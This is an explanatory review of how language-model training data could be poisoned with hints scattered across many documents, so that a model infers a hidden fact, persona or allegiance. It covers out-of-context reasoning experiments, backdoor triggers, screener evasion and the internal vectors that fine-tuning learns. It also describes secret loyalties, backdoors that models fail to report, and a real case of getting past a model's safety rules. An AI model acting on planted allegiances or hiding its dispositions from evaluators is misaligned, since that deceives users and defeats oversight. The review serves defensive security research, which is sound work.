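# Inferring latent facts from scattered training evidence as a route for data poisoning

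## Data poisoning and reasoning from training data

Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because much of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can write. Usually, someone who read one of the tampered documents could tell what the attacker was trying to teach. But language models can sometimes infer a fact that none of their training documents states, by combining hints from many of them. An attacker might therefore scatter hints of a message across thousands of texts, none of which states it, and rely on the model to infer it during training. The message might be a false claim, a persona (a consistent character whose traits and views the model adopts in its answers),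 or an allegiance to a company or government.

### Stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a broad corpus drawn mostly from the web. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, in this case example conversations. Other methods then push the model toward answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Researchers also use fine-tuning by itself to run experiments on existing models because it takes relatively little compute.

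Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives an idea of the scale because its makers published every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics, code and question-answering, then on long documents, and finally post-training. Removing duplicates cut the pool of web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion, still too many for any team of people to read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that scraping data from a wide range of public sources makes models more vulnerable to poisoning.

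### Poisons, backdoors and triggers

Attackers often poison training data to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger the model acts normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, used a simple, conspicuous poison. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so anyone who opened one would have seen readable prose turn into nonsense. Models trained on a corpus containing 250 such documents wrote gibberish after the trigger and sensible text otherwise, at sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

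Something similar has happened outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories in 2025. The text entered the training data of DeepSeek R1, and users could then get past the model's safety rules.

Researchers use "poisoning" in different senses. Some apply it to any interference with training, including cases where the attacker trains a corrupted model and hands it over. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, call that last case model poisoning and reserve "data poisoning" for attacks in which the victim runs the training and the attacker manipulates only the data. They also include poisons that need no inserted trigger, where the behaviour appears on the inputs the attacker cares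 about. A planted persona would typically be of this kind.

### The Pangolin experiment

In the gibberish poison, the training text demonstrates the behaviour. A subtler poison would only describe a behaviour and rely on the model to carry it out. The model would need out-of-context reasoning, which means using information seen in training but absent from the prompt to answer or act. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and wants the answer immediately. A model that replies "Camilo José Cela" has presumably combined two facts from training, her birth year and that year's prize winner, without writing down the step between them.

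According to Evans, *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to define the idea. The researchers invented seven chatbots, each with a single habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code, and Albatross answers everything incorrectly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on descriptions of these habits, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then prompted the model with a chatbot's name and a question in English. To pass as Pangolin, the model had to reply in German, though nothing in the prompt mentioned German.

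At first this did not work. After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6% averaged over the seven chatbots, compared with 2% without that training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise. Training on 300 different paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", raised the score to 17%. Even the smallest models could learn to recite the descriptions, but acting on them was harder, and larger models were better at it.

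The score fell when the model had to combine information from two documents. In this version, the prompt identified the assistant only as the one made by Latent, an invented company. Some training documents said that Latent had released Pangolin, others said that Pangolin speaks German, and none said both. The best model averaged 9%, but with one of the prompts, GPT-3 models answered in German on most test questions.

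Another experiment in the same paper bears more directly on poisoning, because it shows that a statement absorbed in one stage of training can change what a model learns in the next. The researchers used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to train LLaMA-7B, a smaller model, to write film reviews. A review could earn up to 1 point for a positive tone, and any review in German earned 10 more. The prompt named Pangolin but did not mention the language. Models that had already trained on the Pangolin descriptions quickly learned to write in German, and did so 88% of the time after 500 training steps. Models that had not seen the descriptions never learned to do this.

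Evans describes GPT-3 as much weaker than recent models at this sort of multi-step reasoning, so a score of 17% is weak evidence of what current systems can do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a newer setting in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, training models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poison making up 0.1% of the corpus in their main runs. Some of the poison stated in ordinary prose, as a manual or change log might, that a certain command follows a certain cue. The backdoor persisted through clean post-training. In a model of 4 billion parameters, an ordinary-looking cue produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rarer and odder cue. The backdoor barely appeared right after pretraining, but emerged once fine-tuning had taught the model the format of a conversation. In most configurations,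 documents that described the behaviour worked better than sample dialogues that demonstrated it.

### Facts that no document states

The fact that Pangolin answers in German appears explicitly in hundreds of training sentences, so a screener looking for it would need to find only one. The rule that Hu and colleagues planted is likewise explicit and could be found the same way, however dull the surrounding text.

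A latent fact is a fact, rule or trait that shapes many training documents but is stated in none of them. Suppose that a thousand web pages each give the timetable of one train, and that all of them call a certain English town "Station 14". On one page, a train from Crewe reaches Station 14 in about 35 minutes, which fits Manchester, Shrewsbury and several smaller places. On another, a train from Hereford takes a little under an hour, which makes Manchester very unlikely. Because trains vary in speed and stops, two or three pages can't settle which town it is, but only Shrewsbury fits all thousand. A model that had learned this in training could tell a user that Station 14 is on the River Severn, although no timetable mentions a river. A person checking the pages one at a time would find only accurate, ordinary timetables.

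Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, named this ability inductive out-of-context reasoning. In their definition, a model trains on documents generated by a process that depends on a hidden value. The test questions also depend on that value but differ in form from anything in training, so the model can do well on them only if it has learned the value itself. In one of their experiments, a fine-tuned model identified an unnamed city this way. They worried that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from a corpus and still leave enough hints for a model to recover it. An attacker using a distributed poison, whose content can be read only from many documents together, would exploit the same ability on purpose by writing the hints and leaving out the statement.

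Success with a poisoning attack that works through retrieved documents is weak evidence about one that works through training data, and vice versa. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, 2026) proposes an attack that also spreads its signal over several plausible documents, but its target is a system that searches a collection of texts and adds what it finds to the prompt. The fragments are therefore together in the prompt when the model answers, and anyone who inspects the prompt can compare them too. Fragments in a training corpus may be billions of documents apart, and none of them is in the prompt when the model answers.

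### Attacker, screener and success

The relevant attacker is an outsider. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe someone who has only public access to the web but can automate the posting of comments. This person has no access to the developer's code, data or model and does not know which pages a crawler will visit, but can run publicly released filtering tools on their own text before posting it. The attacker in Hu and colleagues' study knows just as little about the training recipe. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely to try this kind of attack, ahead of disloyal employees and terrorist groups. They also point out that an outsider cannot control whether a given text survives filtering or has the intended effect.

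An insider is better placed than an outsider because post-training data is mostly private, and someone inside the company could access it and study the filters. Insiders matter here because *Connecting the Dots* relied on fine-tuning, so its results apply most directly to an attacker who can access a fine-tuning dataset. Extending those results to text scattered around the web requires separate evidence.

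The attacker adds a set of documents to the training data. Each document is true or at least unobjectionable, and none states the latent fact or pairs a trigger with a behaviour.

The attacker faces a screener that decides whether to keep each document by looking at that document alone, without information about the attacker's goal. The screener may be a simple rule, a small classifier, another language model or a person. Large parts of real pipelines work this way. For example, the quality classifier for Olmo 3 scores each web page separately. Deduplication compares documents with each other, but it looks for repeated wording, so it could miss two timetables for different trains that involve the same hidden town but have no sentence in common. Developers can also analyse the corpus as a whole or examine the finished model.

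The attack succeeds if, after post-training, the model shows the intended trait or allegiance clearly more often than the same model trained without the poison, on ordinary prompts that contain none of the poison text. The attacker also wants the model to remain as capable as before. Fendley and colleagues list these as separate measurements, called attack success rate and clean performance. They also list persistence through later training, the amount of data the attacker needs, and stealth, which they measure separately for the poisoned data and the poisoned model.

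A persona that affects every answer is harder to hide than a backdoor, which appears only when triggered. Banerjee and Aarne rate broad political bias as the least worrying form of subversion because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about politics. They worry more about a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation, but doubt that poisoning pretraining data is precise enough to create one.

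### Five conditions

For a distributed poison to succeed, all of the following have to hold:

1. The message can be split into documents that each look harmless.
2. Enough of those documents survive filtering to reach the training data.
3. The model infers the message, although the fragments are a tiny part of what it trains on.
4. The model acts on what it has inferred, and still does so after post-training.
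5. Nobody finds the poison, either in the corpus or in the trained model.

An attacker could easily split information about a town's location across many training documents, because each train that stops there gives a little evidence of where the town is. It is much less obvious what documents could each give a little evidence of a loyalty.

Whether a poisoned document reaches the final corpus depends partly on luck. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance for comments posted on web pages at 0.13%, by multiplying the probabilities that a page accepts comments, that the crawler's extracted text includes the comment, and that the page then passes the filters. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus has to try nearly 200,000 pages. Each surviving document carries the whole message if the poison is stated outright, but if the message is split into fragments,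 the surviving documents must cover it together, and the attacker can't choose which ones survive.

The evidence on the third and fourth conditions comes from different kinds of experiment. *Connecting the Dots* showed that models can infer facts from fragments, but it used fine-tuning datasets built to supply the evidence, without a large body of unrelated web text around it. Hu and colleagues showed a model acting on planted information after a full course of clean post-training, but their documents stated the rule. Neither result can substitute for the other. The Pangolin models show that a model can meet one condition and largely fail the other, since even the small ones could recite a description that they mostly failed to follow.

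Meeting one condition can also make another harder to meet. If an attacker makes each fragment look more innocent, each gives a weaker hint, so the attack needs more fragments and a search of the whole corpus has more to find. An evaluator is also more likely to notice the attack if it has a stronger effect on the model's answers.

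## How models infer a fact that no document states

*Connecting the Dots* is still the main evidence that a language model can recover a latent fact from fragments. Its five experiments hid different information in training data, from the identity of a city to the bias of a coin, and models recovered some of it far better than the rest. These differences may indicate which messages an attacker could get a model to piece together.

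### The definition

The latent fact, *z*, might be that "City 50337" is Paris. A function *T* produces training documents that depend on *z*, such as statements of how far City 50337 is from Sydney. Researchers draw documents *d*₁, …, *d*ₙ from *T*(*z*) and fine-tune a model on them. A second function, *E*, produces test questions that also depend on *z*, such as which country City 50337 is in. If the model answers these questions better than it could without having learned *z*, it has shown inductive out-of-context reasoning.

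The test questions must differ in form from the training documents and require knowledge from pretraining (nothing in the distance data mentions French food). No training document may appear in the prompt. The researchers also ruled out chain of thought, the reasoning a model can write out before its answer.

| Task | Latent fact | A training document gives | A test question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
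| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | its distance from Sydney, 16,900 km | which food is common there |
| Functions | a codename means "divide by 3 and round down" | the input 19 and the output 6 | for a definition in Python |
| Mixture of Functions | the data come from two functions, *x* − 1 and 3*x* | three inputs and outputs from one of the two | which functions could have been used |
| Coins | a coin lands heads 70% of the time | the result of one flip | whether heads is the likelier side |
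| Parity Learning | each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | whether the sum of several of them is odd or even | the value of one variable |

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. They trained several copies for each task, usually with new codenames for each copy, and varied the wording or layout of the documents. A model's score was the probability it gave to the correct answer.

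### Five hidden cities

The hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each, the researchers took 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no nearby town would reveal the answer. They asked for the distance and compass direction of each known city, in five wordings. A few comparisons between the hidden cities brought the total to 5,045 training items per hidden city and 25,225 in all. The researchers added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance before rounding it, which kept models from matching it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

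Ten fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models correctly named the city behind a codename 56% of the time on average. When choosing a typical dish of the city's country from five options, with the wrong ones taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right dish 57% probability, compared with 20% for a random guess. Choosing the dish requires linking the codename to a country and the country to its food, so the models had learned more than how to recite the city's name.

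The set-up made this easier than an attacker's task would be. Every prompt, in both training and testing, began with an explanation that a GPS company gives each city an ID and that the assistant has access to the real names. Every document therefore stated that City 50337 was a real city, without naming it. Text scattered around the web would have to provide that context itself.

The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities as the hidden ones. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 mistook it for Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the training data. Models could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Similarly, a model trained on the timetables for Station 14 might well infer Manchester, although only Shrewsbury fits them all. A latent fact that the model already treats as likely is probably much easier to plant than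 an obscure one.

### Learning or guessing

A fine-tuned model asked to name an unknown city, such as City 50337, might answer Paris only because Paris is a likely guess for any city. Comparing its score with that of a model without the fine-tuning doesn't rule this out. That model has no training data about City 50337 and mostly refuses to answer, so it scores close to zero, and almost any fine-tuned model would look good by comparison.

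For most questions the researchers therefore used a harder baseline, which keeps the answer fixed and shuffles the prompts. Suppose one codename stands for *x* + 14. They compared how often the fine-tuned model answered *x* + 14 when asked about that codename with how often it gave the same answer when asked about the others. A model that has only become more likely to answer *x* + 14 whatever the codename will score the same on both. If a model picks at random among the 19 functions in the experiment, both scores will average 1 in 19, or about 5%.

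The researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the original model on multiple-choice questions about cities, where refusal is less of a problem. They also varied the wrong options, using the world's most populous cities in one version and other cities in the same country in another, because a model may favour the most prominent option.

Beating these baselines shows that learning took place, but they can be easy to beat. *Connecting the Dots* notes that the shuffled score falls further if a model sometimes gives irrelevant answers, which makes it an easier baseline to beat. An attacker needs a model that gives the intended answer often, and several results that the paper counts as successes fall well short of that.

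### Functions, with and without names

In the Functions task, each of 19 simple functions had a random six-letter codename. The training set contained 96,000 short Python snippets with their outputs. About half applied one function to one number between −99 and 98, so a model saw each combination of function and input roughly 13 times. The rest combined functions, using only eight of the 19.

When asked what a codename computed, GPT-3.5 could write a working definition for most of the simple functions. It struggled with those that both multiply and add, such as −5*x* + 3. It defined *x* − 1 correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign of being able to define *x* + 5. It often answered *x* + 1, *x* + 2 or *x* + 3 instead, so it had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not say which. The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference and warned that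 results for single functions are noisy.

To test whether the model had only recognised functions common in its pretraining data, the researchers repeated the experiment with constants of up to about a thousand. The model could still define functions such as *x* + 883. It could also invert functions, giving an input that would produce a stated output, although training had only shown the input first. This is surprising because models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. The researchers guess that the model avoids this problem with simple functions because it already knows from pretraining how to invert them.

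Combining two latent facts was much harder. GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points on questions that applied one hidden function to the output of another, and by 20 points on questions that added or subtracted the outputs of two functions. Without the exercises with the other eight functions, the task was too hard for the model. At least with models like these, a message that requires a model to infer two facts and combine them would be a poor choice for a distributed poison.

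A model can also use a function well but describe it badly. In an online discussion of *Connecting the Dots*, one of the researchers reported a correlation of only about 0.16 between how well models predicted outputs for numbers outside the training range and how well they defined the same functions. One model got 82% of those outputs right for 1.75*x*, yet its definitions included 2*x*, 3.5*x* and 15.72*x*. This gap could help a poisoner, because a model might act on a latent fact that it cannot state when an evaluator asks. But the model might also learn only to predict the poisoned documents, without using the fact in any other way.

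All of these functions had names, which the model could associate with what it learned. An attacker might plant a persona or allegiance without a codename, because they want it to show in the model's ordinary answers. The closest test of this case is Mixture of Functions. For each run, the researchers picked two of five functions and trained a model on 6,000 documents. Each document showed three inputs with their outputs, all from one of the two functions, without naming the function or hinting that there were two.

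The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. They were also asked to pick, from a list of all five functions, the ones that could have produced the data. Only the exact pair counted as correct, and the models did poorly but better than the baseline. They correctly said that there were two functions more often than the untrained model did. Each question followed a sample of training-style prompts with the answers blanked out, which the researchers found helpful, so the questions still relied on the training format. So it is possible for a model to infer something the training data never names, but the evidence for this is the weakest in the study, and this is the case closest to what an attacker would want.

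### Coins and hidden variables

The coin experiment tested whether models could pool evidence when each document contains very little. Each training run used two fair coins, one biased towards heads, and one equally biased towards tails. The biased coins landed on their favoured side 70% of the time in half of the runs and 80% of the time in the other half. Each coin had 1,500 documents, each reporting something that depended on a single flip.

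The researchers then asked each model whether a coin's bias was 70% or 80%. Every model favored 80%, but those trained on 80% coins favored it more strongly. From the probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Even an ideal observer would need at least 122 flips to make that distinction with 90% reliability, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents.

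This result is impressive as a measure of what the models retained from training, but a user who asked a model trained on a 70% heads coin would usually have got the wrong answer. This may be partly because the models exaggerated the bias during training. For a coin that landed heads 80% of the time, they predicted heads more than 90% of the time. The researchers suspected that the cause was either the chat models' earlier training, which tends to make their predictions overconfident, or something undisclosed in OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

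The models did better on questions about the direction of the bias. GPT-3.5 could say which side a coin favoured and bet accordingly, although it failed to tell biased coins from fair ones. GPT-4 did well at both. An attacker who wanted to bias a model's opinion would need the model to infer only the direction. However, the coin data was limited as a model for poisoning because it contained only 120 distinct items and the bias lay entirely in how often each one recurred. Deleting exact duplicates would have removed the bias.

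In Parity Learning, the models had to infer the values of eight variables, four equal to 1 and four equal to 0. Each of the 32,000 documents gave only the parity (odd or even) of a sum of four to six variables, which usually reveals nothing about any one of them. A few documents reveal a value because a variable can occur twice in a sum and cancel out. When asked directly for a variable's value, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 assigned the correct value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. It could also use the values in new code, for example to decide which of two words a program would print.

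The models were trained on so narrow a task that they often answered 0 or 1 even when the question called for something else. For several types of question, the researchers had to add worked examples with different variables to the prompt to restore the original model's abilities. An attacker would want to avoid this kind of damage because it shows up in ordinary use.

### When the inference happens

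A model could pass these tests in two ways. It might memorise the training documents, then recall the relevant ones and work out the answer when asked. Or training might gradually build the answer into the model, so that the model doesn't have to work it out when asked.

For evidence on this, the researchers gave the documents to GPT-3.5 in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. They used up to 200 documents, chosen for their relevance to the question, and again did not let the model write out its reasoning. The model essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. It beat the baseline on both function tasks but did worse overall than the fine-tuned models. Going from 10 documents to 200 made little or no difference.

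If GPT-3.5 cannot locate a city from 200 distances in its prompt, it is unlikely to do so from distances that it must first recall. The researchers therefore concluded that models probably learn the latent value during fine-tuning. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of relevant documents while the prompt held at most 200, and nobody had tuned the prompts to improve performance. GPT-4o, a newer model, did better than GPT-3.5 with the city documents in its prompt, though still not as well as fine-tuned models. The argument is weaker for a model that can infer more from its prompt without writing out its reasoning.

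Evans similarly thinks that in some inductive cases, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress the data. One reader of the online summary of *Connecting the Dots* suggested how this might work. The model already has an internal representation of a function like *x* − 176, since it can discuss the function when it appears in a prompt. At first, the codename slightly activates many such representations, more or less at random. Each training step then strengthens its link to the one that best predicts the outputs. After thousands of steps, the codename reliably activates that representation, so the model can use the codename to do anything it could already do with *x* − 176, including writing out the function.

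On this account the result is not very surprising, and the reader doubted that "reasoning" was the right word for it. The researchers agreed that such explanations make sense, but added that models predict the training data much more reliably than they state the facts behind it, so learning to do the first does not automatically bring the second. For poisoning, the choice of word matters less than the account's reliance on the model already having the concept. Models already have concepts of famous cities and simple arithmetic, and would have them for many political causes and well-known companies, but not for an invented organisation with unfamiliar aims.

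### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

The researchers ran four of the five tasks on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, leaving out Functions because fine-tuning GPT-4 was expensive. On each of the four, GPT-4 did better on average across the task's questions. On Locations it was also better at the training task itself, with an average error of about 180 km compared with 280 km for GPT-3.5. On the other three tasks the two models predicted held-out training data about equally well, so GPT-4's advantage there must have come from being better able to use the information.

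Nobody outside OpenAI knows how far GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in architecture, training data or how the service fine-tunes them, so size is only one possible explanation for GPT-4's better results. In the coin task, some of its lead may just reflect better general reasoning about bets and probabilities, and it was no better than GPT-3.5 at stating a coin's exact bias. However, the researchers chose the tasks and training settings by trying them on GPT-3.5, which if anything should have favoured that model. They also trained fewer copies of GPT-4, and two models are too few to establish a trend. Both models are now several generations old.

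### From special datasets to the web

The researchers were cautious about their results. They had chosen problems on which they expected success, and although nearly everything they tried worked, this required adjusting the difficulty of the tasks and the questions. Performance varied a good deal between training runs and with the wording of the prompt. In 2024 they thought models probably could not yet make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, which would require far more complex reasoning than identifying a city or a function.

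For data poisoning, the most serious gap is that these fine-tuning sets contain no unrelated text. The researchers thought the irrelevant material in pretraining data might make inference harder, but that its greater variety might help. They tested neither possibility. They also did not look for the smallest number of documents that would work, so the results show only that 5,045 items per city were enough for GPT-3.5.

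The latent facts were also neutral. A model has no tendency to reject the idea that City 50337 is Paris, and no later training stage was meant to remove it. An allegiance would have to survive post-training that pushes the model toward balanced and helpful answers.

### Later tests

Some later studies test what models can deduce from facts that their training data states outright. Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues, in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models on simple relations such as *a* < *b* and *b* < *c*, then asked about the unstated conclusion *a* < *c* without repeating the premises. Some questions required combining several sources, and performance changed with the complexity of the task.

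Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, reused Pangolin to test whether a model could infer a chatbot's name from its behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about the habits of each of three invented chatbots, without any examples of the chatbots' replies. They then put sample replies from one chatbot into a conversation and asked the model who it was. After a series of replies in German, GPT-4o could identify itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed with the other two. One of these, Axolotl, favoured words that begin with vowels, and GPT-4o was less likely to answer "Axolotl" after seeing such replies than with no examples.

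In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained models in stages on replies with more and more of these vowel words. GPT-4o picked up the habit more strongly if it had already been trained on the descriptions, much as the Pangolin descriptions had helped LLaMA-7B with its film reviews. But the descriptions in both experiments stated the habit explicitly, so neither experiment shows that fragments could prepare a model in the same way.

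*Connecting the Dots* made its models answer at once, whereas many current models write out their reasoning first. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) found that when a question required a model to link several facts from its fine-tuning data, letting it reason before answering worked much better than enriching the training data. Direct reversals remained difficult even with reasoning. The training data stated these facts explicitly, but if the benefit carries over to latent facts, the 2024 scores understate what a current model could recover. Written reasoning might also help a defender, since a model that works out in writing which city City 50337 is leaves a record that someone can read.

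Tests on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have had mixed results. *Connecting the Dots* included one on Parity Learning, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. Both beat the baseline after training on twelve times as many examples as the GPT models. The smaller version was better at stating the variables' values, and the larger one was better at using them in some kinds of code.

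Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, reran Functions and Locations on Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. With LoRA on every layer, the model inferred almost nothing on either task. With LoRA on a single layer, it did well on the function 3*x* + 2 for a range of early and middle layers, and had some success identifying Tokyo if the layer was near the fifteenth. Even a steering vector, one fixed direction added to the model's activations at the codename, was enough for the model to make the inference.

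Wang and colleagues think the single layer probably worked better because it was less prone to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails to learn the general pattern. If they are right, the same documents can lead to inference under one training method and only memorisation under another, and an outside attacker can't choose which method the developer uses. Their result can't be applied directly to pretraining, where a model sees far more varied text and has less opportunity to overfit to any one kind of document. It does show that success on GPT-3.5 did not guarantee success on a newer model.

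## What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning changed inside Gemma 3. In three of their four tasks, it mostly pushed the model's activity in one fixed direction, regardless of the input text. If models usually absorb latent facts this way, some facts should be much easier to plant than others.

### One added vector

A language model processes text through a series of layers. At each token, every layer takes a long list of numbers, the model's activations, and adds its own output to them, which it computes with large matrices of weights. LoRA adds the product of two much thinner matrices, *B* and *A*, to a weight matrix *W*, so that for an input *x* the layer computes (*W* + *BA*)*x* instead of *Wx* (up to a scaling factor). The added term, *BAx*, can differ from token to token. With the setting that Wang and colleagues used, it could have pointed in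 up to 64 independent directions.

LoRA can add a different vector at each token, but here the vectors nearly all lay along the same line. The researchers took the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson chasing the French fleet. They recorded the vector that LoRA added at each token, then compared all 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Almost every pair scored close to 1 or −1. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the vectors could still have been much longer at some tokens than at others.

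To check that this direction produced LoRA's effect, the researchers removed LoRA and added only the averaged vector to the original model. On the function 3*x* + 2, the vector matched LoRA in early layers, though its results varied more and it generalised less well. They then trained steering vectors directly, keeping every weight in the model fixed. For the Functions and Locations tasks, they added the vectors only at the codename. For a third task, in which the model learned to prefer risky or safe options, they added them only at the last token before the answer. These vectors did at least as well as LoRA on all three tasks.

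Finding the vocabulary items closest to a vector sometimes partly reveals what it represents. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce", as well as the unrelated "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the search returned only fragments such as "teger" and "URI", so the evidence that it stands for Tokyo is indirect.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found similar results in other models and tasks. They used the smallest possible LoRA on a single layer, which can add only multiples of one vector. A model fine-tuned this way to write insecure code described its own code as insecure 85% of the time, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned with a much larger LoRA on every layer. The smaller LoRA did somewhat worse on a harder task, where the model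 had to manoeuvre a person into saying a particular word.

### Concepts the model already has

Wang and colleagues propose that the model already represents the latent concept and uses that representation for many purposes. Training finds a vector that activates the representation, which enables the other uses without separate training. A reader of *Connecting the Dots* had suggested something similar about codenames.

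If the hypothesis is right, a well-known target would need less evidence than an invented one, because training would first have to build the representation of the invented target. Wang and colleagues did not test this, since they did not vary how familiar the target was or count how many documents each one needed.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, came close to testing it. They fine-tuned five models on statements about invented people. The training data gave a city for every person but a language for only a fifth of them, and no document stated the rule linking cities to languages. The models then ranked ten candidate answers for each remaining person's language. With real pairs, such as Paris and French, the right answer had an average rank between 0 and 0.13, where 0 is the top. When the researchers shuffled the languages, so that people in Paris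 might speak Japanese, the average rank ranged from 0.19 to 4.55, the worst of which is no better than guessing. Results for arbitrary pairs, such as a country and a programming language, fell in between.

Familiarity helped every model, but most also learned false or arbitrary rules, sometimes from as few as four example people per rule. These rules connected things the models knew well, like Paris and Japanese, so rules about an invented organisation might be harder to learn.

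The most direct test so far is Mehri and Schütze (2026), *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took 70 relations that models already know, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then trained models on sentences about individual places, for example that the emblem of Italy in a certain novel shows the crab, but never on the rule that European places have crabs. Finally, they asked about places they had left out of the training sentences, such as Munich.

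Before this training, the researchers measured how well a linear probe (a very simple classifier) could read the continent from the model's activations at the place name. The more accurately the probe could read a relation, the better the fine-tuned model did on places that were not in its fine-tuning data. Within each of 11 models, the correlation across relations was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model could recall the original answers, how often the places appear in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples. The models' mistakes also fit this pattern. When a model gave Munich the zebra, "Asia" was more often among the probe's top guesses for Munich than among the original model's own. The researchers trained all of each model's weights, so the result does not depend on LoRA.

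This supports the hypothesis, but a model may recall facts about a company reliably and still store them in a form that new learning can't easily use. A company's fame is therefore only a rough guide to how easily an attacker could plant new facts about it. The study is correlational and measured accuracy after a fixed course of training, so it doesn't show how many fewer documents an attacker would need if a concept were readable.

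Similar evidence comes from training data that openly shows bad behaviour. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), researchers trained a model to misbehave in one domain of a synthetic dataset, and the misbehaviour spread further to other domains on tasks the model had previously learned well.

### Results that fit less well

LoRA on every layer could have learned the same vector as LoRA on one layer, but it failed where single-layer LoRA worked. Training can therefore fail to find a representation even when one exists.

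Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random seeds and found that they had low cosine similarity with each other. This is evidence against the hypothesis that training finds the model's own direction for a concept, since repeated runs should then arrive at similar vectors. The learned vectors also had little in common with the difference between the model's activations at the function's real name and at its codename, the obvious candidate for that direction, although adding this difference also worked in early layers. Perhaps many different vectors can trigger the same later computation. That would be consistent with a weaker form of the hypothesis, but a defender could not then look for a planted concept by checking one known direction.

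Bozoukov and colleagues found that their vectors for insecure code and for risky choices were nearly perpendicular, and concluded that the model represents the two traits separately. That comparison is weak evidence by itself, because vectors for the same function can differ this much across seeds. Better evidence is that a vector from one domain had little effect in the other, where at most 22% of answers showed the trait.

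In Wang and colleagues' fourth task, the model learned a backdoor that made it choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. Adding a fixed vector, whether or not the trigger was present, was enough to produce this behaviour. The vector seems to work by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to. But when asked whether they had a backdoor, the models trained with LoRA and with the vector both scored below the original model. Both methods taught the behaviour without producing out-of-context reasoning about it, so the hypothesis has no support yet for conditional behaviour.

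A more basic worry is that the constant vector may be a side effect of narrow training sets. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, many trained on documents that stated false facts outright. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them slightly better by always favoring baking. They found this kind of bias even on the first few words of random web text. Removing it made models worse at predicting the fine-tuning data and, in two of the three models they checked, better at predicting ordinary text.

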